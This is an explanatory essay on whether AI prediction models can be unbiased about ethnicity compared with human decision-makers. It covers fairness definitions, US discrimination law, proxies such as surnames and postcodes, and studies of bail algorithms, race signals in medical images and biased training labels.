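# Can an AI system be unbiased about ethnicity, and how does it compare with unbiased human decision-makers?

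## What it would mean for a decision-maker to be unbiased about ethnicity

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical models treat people and groups justly. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will miss a hearing, and employers, hospitals and welfare offices to rank applicants, patients and claims. Much of the field took shape around a dispute over ethnicity and COMPAS, a program that many US courts consult on a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had no later arrest, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. The two sides meant different things by "biased", and both findings hold in the same data, as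 *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) explains.

"Bias" is a loose term. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry (Birhane, 2026), applies it to results that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", and a decision can be one of these without being another. "Ethnicity" is also loose, covering membership of an ethnic or racial group whether an official recorded it, the person reported it, or somebody guessed it from a name or a face.

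### The parts of a decision

A judge, for example, may have to decide whether to release an arrested person or detain them until trial. The judge has a file listing the person's charge, past convictions, past missed hearings, age and address. The judge uses it to estimate how likely the person is to miss court, and orders detention if the risk seems too high. If the person is released, the court learns some months later whether they appear.

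A model follows the same steps using numbers. Its developers collect records of past defendants, each with a label, which is a recorded stand-in for the outcome, such as an arrest in place of an offence. They fit a formula that turns the recorded facts about a person, x, into a score s(x), which estimates the probability of the outcome. The court picks a threshold t and flags everyone for whom s(x) ≥ t. A single case cannot prove a score right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a score of 0.7 is accurate if about seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even if a particular person does not.

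A judge who detains some defendants and frees others based on risk is in effect scoring them and applying a threshold, though judges rarely write down a score and their thresholds may drift from one morning to the next. So, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, throwing out the model does not get rid of the problems that come with prediction. A judge can weigh what detention would do to a defendant's children, while a model usually predicts only one or two outcomes, and everything else is left to whoever sets the threshold. Neither the judge nor the model chooses who gets arrested, so the decisions of either can be even-handed among defendants and still pass on the unfairness of the policing that brought them to court.

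The last step, the outcome, is often missing, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court or whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Developers then have to extrapolate from the people whom earlier judges released, or assume that those judges were right about everyone they detained, which Mitchell and colleagues think is unlikely to hold. Judges learn from the same one-sided evidence, since they can find out that a defendant they released missed a hearing, but not that one they detained would have attended.

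### Counting the errors

Suppose a court rated 100 defendants, released all of them regardless, and waited to see what happened. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Missed the hearing | Appeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all defendants who missed the hearing, 20 of 100, or 20%. The court had flagged 15 of the 20 who missed it, so the true positive rate is 75%. It had also flagged 10 of the 80 who appeared, so the false positive rate is 12.5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged defendants who missed the hearing, 15 of 25, or 60%.

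Most confusion about these rates comes from the denominator. The same 10 false positives are also 40% of the flagged defendants. Statisticians call this figure the false discovery rate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it the "false positive rate". ProPublica's complaint was about the false positive rate, while the company's defence was about the positive predictive value. Which rate matters depends on who is asking. A defendant who intends to appear has reason to worry about the 12.5% false positive rate, while a judge looking at a flag wants to know the 60% positive predictive value. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes the same point about hiring, where a qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate, the chance that a qualified person gets the job.

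### Three meanings of "unbiased"

In the plainest sense, an unbiased decision-maker does not use ethnicity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this anti-classification, which requires the same decision for any two people whose recorded facts are identical apart from protected traits such as ethnicity. A developer can guarantee this for a model by deleting the ethnicity column from its data, but no one can guarantee it for a judge who sees the defendant's face. The definition's weakness is that it still allows the use of proxies, which are other facts, such as an address, that can indicate ethnicity.

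A more demanding meaning is that the decision would be the same if only the person's ethnicity were different. This condition can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, only the sign of ethnicity that the decision-maker sees changes. Researchers can test this directly by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name, a design that social scientists widely regard as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). On the broad reading, the person would have belonged to another group all along, and whatever follows from that would have changed too, perhaps including their neighbourhood, school and employment record. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes the broad reading.

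Their example of a car insurer trying to predict accidents shows how much these meanings differ. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer charges more for red cars and never looks at ethnicity, so it passes the test of not using ethnicity. It also passes the narrow test, since changing the ethnicity on the form would not change the price. But it fails the broad test, because a careful driver from the group pays extra for choosing a red car and might well have chosen a blue one if they had belonged to another group.

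Adding ethnicity to the formula corrects it. In a simple linear version, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, let the taste for red be X = aA + bU, and let accidents be Y = cU. Then U = (X − aA)/b, so Y = (c/b)X − (ac/b)A. A formula fitted to both X and A will have those weights, and the second term subtracts exactly the part of the taste for red that has nothing to do with driving. But two owners of equally red cars now pay different prices if their ethnicities differ, so the corrected formula fails both tests that the original passed.

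The repair also depends on knowing what causes what, which is given in the example but which a real insurer would have to guess. Statisticians disagree about whether "if she had been white" is a well-defined supposition; some accept only interventions that a person could carry out, such as changing the name on a CV. One compromise, which Mitchell and colleagues describe, is to judge each causal path from ethnicity to the decision separately. If ethnicity affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, someone has to decide whether that path is acceptable, because mathematics can't settle the question.

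Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the whole approach. She argues that calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, so identifying discrimination requires an account of what the ethnic categories mean in a society and a moral theory of how people in them ought to fare. In her view, an experiment that changes a variable can't provide either. Her objection seems strongest against the broad reading and against the claim that passing a name-swap test shows a decision-maker is unbiased. It is weaker against treating a failed test as evidence of bias, because under few moral theories is it acceptable for employers to call back one of two identical applicants less often because of a name.

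The third meaning is that results or errors are equal across groups. Its versions include equal rates of selection (demographic parity), equal true and false positive rates (equal error rates), and a given score corresponding to the same frequency of the outcome in every group (calibration). These versions can conflict with one another, and a decision-maker can be unbiased in another sense without satisfying all of them. For example, COMPAS does not take race as an input, so in the plainest sense it does not use ethnicity, yet its false positive rates differ by race.

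Conversely, a model can select groups at equal rates while applying different rules to their members. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara checks for this by training a second model to guess people's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decisions. If the guesses beat chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, whatever its selection rates.

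### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of ethnicity, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment in employment "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, which shut many black workers out of better jobs, and neither requirement had much to do with performing those jobs well. The Supreme Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent was no defence.

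This does not require equal results. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the disparity would have been lawful if the diploma had been necessary for the work. A claim now has three steps. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Auditors often begin with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny.

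An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit.

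The federal government is now directly challenging the disparate-impact doctrine. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, relies on *Ricci* to argue that the threat of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. It would limit the doctrine to practices that point to likely intentional discrimination. That is a contested reading of *Griggs*, in which the Court looked to "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". In July 2026 the Education Department dropped the standard for schools, over the objections of 60 civil rights and education groups, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Title VII itself remains in force, and the June opinion does not end private suits or claims under state law, as the National Law Review's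 *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

Economists give two reasons why a decision-maker might treat groups differently. The first is prejudice, which Gary Becker called a "taste" for discrimination, as when an employer gives up profit by turning away excellent minority applicants. Becker included ignorance of people's abilities in this category as well as hostility. The second is statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses a group average to judge an individual because doing so makes the judgment more accurate.

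Statistical discrimination can arise when an employer uses a test that measures ability imperfectly. The best estimate of a person's ability is then a weighted average, r × (own score) + (1 − r) × (group average), where r is the reliability of the test. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group with an average of 60 and the other from a group with an average of 50. With r = 0.6, the employer rates them 66 and 62, and the second applicant loses the job despite having the same score. With a better test, r = 0.9, the ratings are 69 and 68. Better information reduces statistical discrimination, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) observes, but it would not reduce discrimination by an employer who simply dislikes the group.

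Sources differ on how far US law tolerates the practice. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* says some forms are legal if the decision-maker can prove that other information would work less well. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), discussing sex, says that openly using the trait is forbidden even when the statistics are convincing. The stricter view is correct for race in hiring, because Title VII has a narrow exception for job requirements that involve sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

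Accuracy does not fully justify statistical discrimination morally either. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites an economic model in which minority workers invest less in acquiring skills because they expect less reward for them, so the employer's belief helps to create the difference it relies on. A predictive model has no taste for discrimination, but if its developers give it ethnicity as an input, it will discriminate statistically whenever that lowers its error. The labels it is trained on may also record other people's prejudice.

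### Which ethnicity, and which kind of AI

All of these tests need ethnic categories, and countries define them differently. In the British census, people choose their own ethnic group. US federal forms long had separate questions on race and Hispanic origin. French law forbids most collection of ethnic data, so researchers there use nationality, parents' birthplace or names instead, while Dutch statistics start from the country where a person and their parents were born. Nationality is a legal status and can miss ethnicity altogether. The Dutch-born child of Moroccan parents, for example, may appear in the records only as Dutch. These differences reflect each country's history of migration, slavery, empire or persecution, and its view of whether counting minorities protects or endangers them. Countries also change what data they collect. Large US companies reported their workers' race and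 ethnicity every year from 1966 until the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in December 2026 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Without such records, outsiders can still test a company by swapping the names on applications, but they cannot compare its selection rates across ethnic groups.

The term "AI system" also covers different kinds of model. The models described so far learn from a table of past cases to predict one defined outcome, and their developers can check the scores against what happened, at least for the people who were released or hired. A general language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. An employer can ask it to rate a CV out of ten without specifying which outcome the rating should predict. There may be no fixed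 threshold, and a seven need not correspond to any particular rate of success. The applicant's name is also part of the input unless someone removes it. The employer can run the name-swap test on such a system immediately, but can calculate error rates only after deciding what a good hire is and following enough people to count the errors.

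## Proxies: why leaving ethnicity out of the data does not remove it

People who defend a predictive model against a charge of bias often point out that ethnicity is not among its inputs. They argue that because the model's score depends only on its inputs, it cannot depend on ethnicity, and so the model cannot discriminate by ethnicity.

This is right in one narrow sense, since such a model, like the car insurer's original formula, passes the test of changing only the recorded ethnicity. But the argument also depends on the remaining inputs carrying no information about ethnicity, and they usually carry some. In discussing COMPAS, the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) argues that calling a tool unbiased requires showing that its formula leaves out race, that it predicts about equally well for each group, and that its inputs do not correlate with race so strongly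 that they act as proxies. Most court tools would have difficulty meeting the last requirement. Yang and Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) used data from New York's pretrial system and found that nearly all commonly used algorithms include variables that correlate with race, to the disadvantage of Black defendants.

In an invented example, a lender has equal numbers of borrowers from groups A and B, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B default. Nine in ten members of group B have a surname from a certain list, as do one in ten members of group A. Within each group, people with these surnames default exactly as often as people without them. A model that receives surnames but not ethnicity can still use them to predict default, because 90% of the people with a listed surname belong to group B. It will score those people at 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, and everyone else at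 11%. The average score is then 18.2% in group B and 11.8% in group A, so the model reproduces 6.4 points of the 10-point difference between the groups without an ethnicity column. It also scores members of group A who have a listed surname at 19%, nearly double their actual default rate of 10%.

The lender could delete the surname, but a model can still infer ethnicity by combining weaker clues. Suppose that ten facts about a borrower are each 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, and independent of one another within each group. If the groups are equally large, the odds that someone with all ten belongs to the first group are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Few people have all ten, and real facts are correlated, but a model may have hundreds to combine. If the data include free text, the writer's dialect can also be a clue.

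### Stand-ins and relevant facts

Almost everything about a person's circumstances correlates with ethnicity, so correlation alone is too broad a test for a harmful proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) defines it as the use of a neutral-looking trait that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful for prediction because it correlates with membership of that group. One of Prince's examples is a life insurer that uses people's Facebook "likes" to predict mortality, where the likes are informative because they indicate race.

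A developer can test the second part of the definition statistically by holding ethnicity fixed and checking whether the trait still predicts the outcome. Let X be the trait, let A be 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, and suppose the outcome Y equals bX + cA, plus chance. If the developer fits a model to X alone, the weight on X becomes b + cd, where d measures how strongly X indicates membership of the group. The b is what X predicts in its own right, and the cd is what it predicts only because it indicates ethnicity. In the lender's data b is zero, c is 10 points and d is 0.8, so the surname gets a weight of 8 points, which is the difference between 19% and 11%. Yang and Dobbie show that fairly simple statistical methods can remove the cd part, even when every input correlates with race.

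A surname is almost purely a proxy for ethnicity. It may be weakly associated with class or region, but it seems unlikely to affect whether somebody repays a loan.

A postcode can carry both information relevant to the outcome and information about ethnicity, and the mix depends on the outcome being predicted. The distance from someone's home to the courthouse could well affect whether they turn up for a hearing, and flood risk affects what a house is worth to a mortgage lender. In a segregated city, the postcode also indicates ethnicity. A developer who cares about distance can calculate it and drop the postcode, which keeps most of b and loses much of cd.

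Prior convictions pass the check easily, because among people of the same ethnicity, those with more convictions are more likely to be arrested again. The variable is therefore not just a proxy for ethnicity. It can still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage, because two people who behave identically can end up with different records if police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily than the other's.

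The definition also doesn't specify what a trait is supposed to be useful for. A university might give preference to applicants whose parents did not go to college. If its aim is to raise ethnic diversity, the preference helps only because it correlates with ethnicity, so it is a proxy under Prince's definition of usefulness. If the university applied the same rule to the same applicants to find students who have achieved a lot with little help, parents' education would be relevant in itself.

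### How a race-blind score produces a racial gap

Prior convictions are a more awkward case, because a developer has a good reason to use them. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) work out how much such inputs contribute to a racial gap in scores. They compare Black and white defendants with the same true outcome, because the two groups may differ overall in how often they miss court. The outcome in their study is whether the person would miss a hearing or be rearrested if released. They call any remaining gap between such people algorithmic discrimination.

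Their analysis covers linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let β (beta) be the weight on an input, and let Γ (gamma) be the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same outcome. Because the score is a weighted sum, the gap in scores is the same weighted sum of the gaps in the inputs:

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Suppose that Black defendants have on average 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants with the same outcome, and that the model adds 0.04 to the score for each conviction. This input then adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, to the average Black defendant's score. With two more invented inputs, the calculation looks like this:

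| Input | Gap (Γ) | Weight (β) | Contribution to the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior convictions | 0.5 | 0.04 | +2.0 points |
| Any missed hearing in the past | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.5 points |
| Drunk-driving charge | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.2 points |
| Total | | | +2.3 points |

Leaving race out of the model sets the weight on race to zero but does not change the other products. They could cancel out, but Arnold and colleagues think this is unlikely by chance.

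### New York's bail records

To calculate Γ, a researcher has to know the true outcome for everyone, including defendants whom a judge detained. Arnold and colleagues get around this using the court's rota. Their data cover 567,687 bail cases heard by 265 judges in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Supervising judges assign the other judges to shifts, so people arrested at about the same time and place get a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance.

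If a judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate of all defendants would be known, because no outcomes would be missing. No judge does this, but some release 85% of defendants or more. The economists therefore plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the curve to 100%. They did the same for the quantities that link misconduct with race and with each input, which provided all the extra information needed for Γ.

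They then fitted a conventional model to the released defendants, using 12 inputs such as age, sex, current charge, past convictions and past missed hearings, but not race. Nearly all the inputs pushed up the scores of Black defendants relative to white defendants with the same outcome. (The study counts Hispanic white defendants as white.) The gap was 2.5 percentage points, or 8%. Before accounting for outcomes, the gap in average scores was only about 3 points, so true differences in misconduct explained little of it. The method relies on an assumption about the curve beyond the most lenient judges, but the estimate stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 points when the economists extended the curve in other ways.

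Even a gap of 2.5 points in scores can produce a larger gap in decisions if many people score close to the threshold. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, examined release recommendations from a more flexible machine-learning model, also without race among its inputs. With the threshold set to release 73% of defendants, as the city's judges did, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That was about three-quarters of the raw difference of 10.4 points. A simpler regression model produced a gap of 6.7 points, so the first model's complexity did not explain the disparity.

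One weakness of both studies is that their "true outcome" includes rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. In the 2024 study, the gap was 1.1 points for predictions of missed hearings alone and 2.4 points for predictions of rearrest alone. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two outcomes are not equally common, but a gap remains when rearrests are left out.

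### Why the correction needs ethnicity

Arnold and colleagues base their repair on their equation, in which the total would be zero whatever the weights if every Γ were zero. Before fitting the model, they subtract from each input its Γ for Black defendants and leave white defendants' inputs unchanged. In the invented example, a Black defendant with two prior convictions is entered in the model as having 1.5. Subtracting the whole raw difference between the groups would generally not work, because some of that difference may be associated with a real difference in outcomes.

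The corrected model had no gap by construction, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The economists call this a rare "free lunch". The accuracy gain came from correcting for missing outcomes, since the conventional model was trained only on released defendants. That correction alone, without closing the racial gap, cut the error by about 12.5%. Closing the gap then raised the error slightly. The journal version, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), also reports that the new models remove the discrimination and predict better.

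The court has to know a defendant's race to apply this correction. If policing leaves Black people with longer records than white people who behave the same way, then two convictions are weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one. A formula that treats their records identically cannot account for this. The corrected formula gives different scores to a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same file, just as the car insurer's corrected pricing differed for equally red cars. This exposes the court to a claim of disparate treatment.

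A developer can move the use of race to an earlier stage by choosing weights that make the products in the equation cancel. If race is not an input, the court then needs no record of the defendant's race. But the developer still needs historical race data to calculate the gaps.

### Race in medical images

Deleting proxies might be possible in a table with named columns, but an X-ray has only pixels. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

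Doctors had widely assumed that chest X-rays did not reveal a patient's race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists identified the patients' race only slightly better than chance. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of an existing X-ray model that nobody had trained to recognise race. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

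Gichoya and colleagues found no single feature that explained how the models identified patients' race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses with no more than 0.61. Removing information about bone density made little difference, and models given a ninth of the image usually did almost as well as those given the whole.

Later work suggests that some of the signal comes from how hospitals take X-rays rather than from patients' bodies. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the technical settings used to take and process an X-ray affect the prediction of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted race from heart ultrasound videos less accurately than they predicted age and sex, did not carry over well to another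 institution, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

The largest survey so far also found a weaker signal than the early X-ray studies did. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients of one New York health system. The AUC for predicting self-reported race averaged 0.662 across 25 organs, ranging from 0.526 for the pancreas, little better than guessing, to 0.793 for skin. When the researchers trained the skin model on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, its AUC fell to 0.728, so differences in disease explain at most part of the signal.

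Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tried the image equivalent of deleting a column from a dataset. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they either blacked out everything in chest X-rays except the area around the lungs or cropped the images to a box around the lungs. On images from the hospital that had supplied the training data, neither method made much difference to how well a classifier could recover race from a disease model's features. On images from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for recovering race from 0.623 to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out lowered it further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696.

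A model whose features reveal race does not necessarily base its diagnoses on race, as Chen and colleagues also stress. The evidence on whether diagnoses depend on race is mixed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many versions of models for the same diseases and found that versions whose features revealed more about race tended to have larger racial gaps in error rates. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. Training methods that suppressed demographic information could close such gaps on the original hospital's data, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

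Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, point to a simpler source of unequal errors, which is using the same threshold for all groups. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in how well any model separated images with a finding from images without it. But some groups had higher scores overall, so a single threshold produced unequal false positive rates. The difference was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. The same pattern appeared when they built models on a network with random, untrained weights. A developer who sees such a gap therefore has reason to check the threshold before retraining the network on the assumption that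 it has learned to recognise race.

### Why removing all the information removes the prediction

A more ambitious plan is to rewrite the data using encoders, models that turn a person's record into new features. Computer scientists have built encoders that are meant to keep whatever predicts the outcome and drop whatever reveals the group, so that any model built on the new features will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no encoder can fully succeed when the groups have different base rates.

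Their proof covers features that meet two conditions. The features must have the same distribution in both groups overall, so nobody can guess a person's group from them. They must also have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, which rules out the kind of gap Arnold and colleagues measured.

In another invented example, 40% of defendants in one group and 20% in a second will miss their next hearing. In both groups, 60% of those who will miss it have missed a hearing before, as have 10% of those who will appear, so a past missed hearing meets the second condition exactly. But 30% of the first group have missed a hearing before (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%), compared with 20% of the second (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). A past missed hearing is therefore evidence that someone belongs to the first group, only because it is evidence that they will miss court and a larger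 share of that group will.

In general, let the base rates be p and q. Let f₁ be the frequency of a feature among people for whom the outcome is true, and f₀ its frequency among people for whom the outcome is false. If these are the same in both groups, then the difference in the feature's overall frequency is

[pf₁ + (1 − p)f₀] − [qf₁ + (1 − q)f₀] = (p − q)(f₁ − f₀)

The first condition requires this to be zero. If p and q differ, then f₁ must equal f₀, so the feature is equally common whether or not the outcome is true and is useless for predicting it. The same is true of every feature and every combination of features.

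Partial removal is possible, and the paper also works out its price. For a yes-or-no decision, the predictive signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It cannot exceed

(gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ difference in base rates

where the error-rate term is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In the example, flagging everyone with a past missed hearing gives a signal of 60% − 10% = 50 points, at the price of a 10-point gap in selection rates. If the court allowed only 5 points of inequality in total, the signal could be at most 25 points. With base rates of 22% and 20%, a 50-point signal would need only 1 point of inequality. So the theorem matters a great deal where recorded outcomes differ sharply between groups and very little where they are nearly equal.

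Matsui Smola and Smola tested three existing types of encoder on two income datasets and on COMPAS data. All stayed within the limit, as they had to, and most fell well short of it. A method that set separate thresholds for each group did reach the limit, up to a point. It did so by using group membership, the information the encoders were supposed to remove.

The paper's title comes from a broader result, that passing any finite list of fairness criteria does not certify a model as fair. Each criterion in the proof compares the average of some quantity between the groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some quantity has unequal averages, however many others match. The mathematics is sound, but "unfair" here covers any difference in averages, including ones that few people would call an injustice, such as one group being a few years older. The theorem on encoders matters more in practice,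 since developers have tried to meet both of its conditions. Even so, it rules out only meeting both at once. A developer who is content with equality among people with the same outcome can achieve it and still make useful predictions.

### What deletion can still do

Deleting surnames loses little useful information, because a surname has little predictive value apart from its link to ethnicity. Replacing a postcode with the distance to the courthouse is often worthwhile too. Ethnicity can still be inferred from the remaining data after either change, but each removes one way that a person's score depends on the average behaviour of their ethnic group.

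Deleting prior convictions has an uncertain effect on the disparity and removes information about the outcome. When the developer refits the model, related inputs such as age or past missed hearings may take up some of the weight, and any gaps between ethnic groups in those inputs would then count for more. Deleting an input can even widen the disparity. In the table above, removing the drunk-driving charge and leaving the other weights alone would raise the gap from 2.3 to 2.5 points, because that input was offsetting part of the gap.

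A developer needs records of ethnicity to find out which of these things will happen, because checking a suspected proxy and calculating Γ both require them. Where the law or company policy prevents anyone from collecting these records, auditors may have to estimate people's ethnicity from their surnames and postcodes.

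## Historical data: which past biases a model learns and which it does not

Even with good records of ethnicity, a developer has to train a model on what earlier decision-makers did and wrote down. Critics warn of "bias in, bias out". They argue that past decision-makers treated an ethnic group worse than others and that their decisions shaped the training data, so a model, which reproduces the patterns in its training data, will treat the group worse too.

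All three premises are often true, but the conclusion does not follow, because prejudice can affect data in different ways. It can change what the label records about a person, which people have a label, how many members of a group appear in the data, or where the next batch of data comes from. A model learns how its inputs relate to the label among the people in its data. It may repeat the prejudice, not learn it, or reverse it, depending on how the prejudice affected that relationship.

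### Three models from one set of searches

As a made-up example, suppose police stop 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and search some of them for contraband. In each group, 100 people behave very suspiciously, and 40% of them are carrying contraband. Another 200 behave slightly suspiciously, and 15% of them are carrying it, as are 2% of the remaining 700. That makes 84 carriers in each group. The officers notice how people behave but do not record it. In group A they search only the people who seem very suspicious, but in group B they also search those who seem slightly suspicious. So they search 100 people in group A and find contraband on 40, and search 300 people in group B and find it on 70.

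A developer could train a model on these records in three ways:

| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether officers searched the person | Everyone stopped | 10% | 30% |
| Whether officers searched the person and found contraband | Everyone stopped | 4% | 7% |
| Whether a search found contraband | People searched | 40% | 23% |
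| *True share carrying contraband* | | *8.4%* | *8.4%* |

The model trained on the officers' decisions reproduces their prejudice because they consistently applied a lower bar for searching one group. Differences unrelated to the recorded facts about the people searched, such as some officers searching more people on a bad day, average out. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, note that developers of hiring software commonly use past hiring decisions as labels in the same way.

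A model also learns the officers' prejudice if its developers assume that everyone the officers did not search was innocent, because that assumption mislabels 44 carriers in group A and only 14 in group B. Some medical models have the same flaw, since their developers count untested patients as healthy.

The model trained only on search results does the opposite and rates group B as the lower risk. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". If the officers had applied the same standard to both groups, 40% of searches would have found something in each. Because they also searched less suspicious members of group B, only 23% of that group's searches did. Both figures greatly overestimate the rate among everyone stopped, but group B's is closer to the true rate.

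### When prejudice reverses

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer searches a person if

P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

where X is what the officer records, U is what the officer notices but does not record, R is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, c is the cost of a search, and τ (tau) is the strength of the prejudice. A larger τ lowers the bar for Black people only. Among Black people with the same recorded facts, those whom officers search are then less suspicious on average, so the share found with contraband falls or stays the same. If τ is as large as c, officers search every Black person they stop. The model's estimates for Black people are then correct, while its estimates for white people are still inflated.

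Prejudice in hiring produces fewer records of the disadvantaged group, but a model trained on those records can still favour that group. Suppose a manager hires both excellent and average candidates from group A, but only excellent ones from group B. If 80% of excellent candidates and 50% of average ones do well in the job, and group A's hires include twice as many average candidates as excellent ones, then 60% of the people hired from group A do well, compared with 80% from group B. A model trained on employees' performance will favour group B. Positive discrimination can harm the people it was meant to help in the same way. If a college admits one group with a lower bar, the students admitted from that group may get lower grades on average, and a model trained on those grades will rate the whole group lower.

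The reversal requires that the data show outcomes only for people the decision-maker selected, that the decision-maker set a different bar for one group, and that the decision-maker used information missing from the data. If the officers in the example had relied only on recorded facts, people with the same file would be equally likely to be carrying contraband whether or not officers had searched them. The model would then neither inherit the prejudice nor reverse it, at least for the kinds of people officers sometimes searched.

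Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of over 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They gave the model facts such as age, build, time and place, but withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop, to stand in for unrecorded information. They then treated half of the searches as if they had never happened, varying the search threshold so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of the searches that remained. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. Because the prejudice was simulated, the exercise shows that the mechanism can occur with realistic records, but not how often it has occurred in systems that police or employers use.

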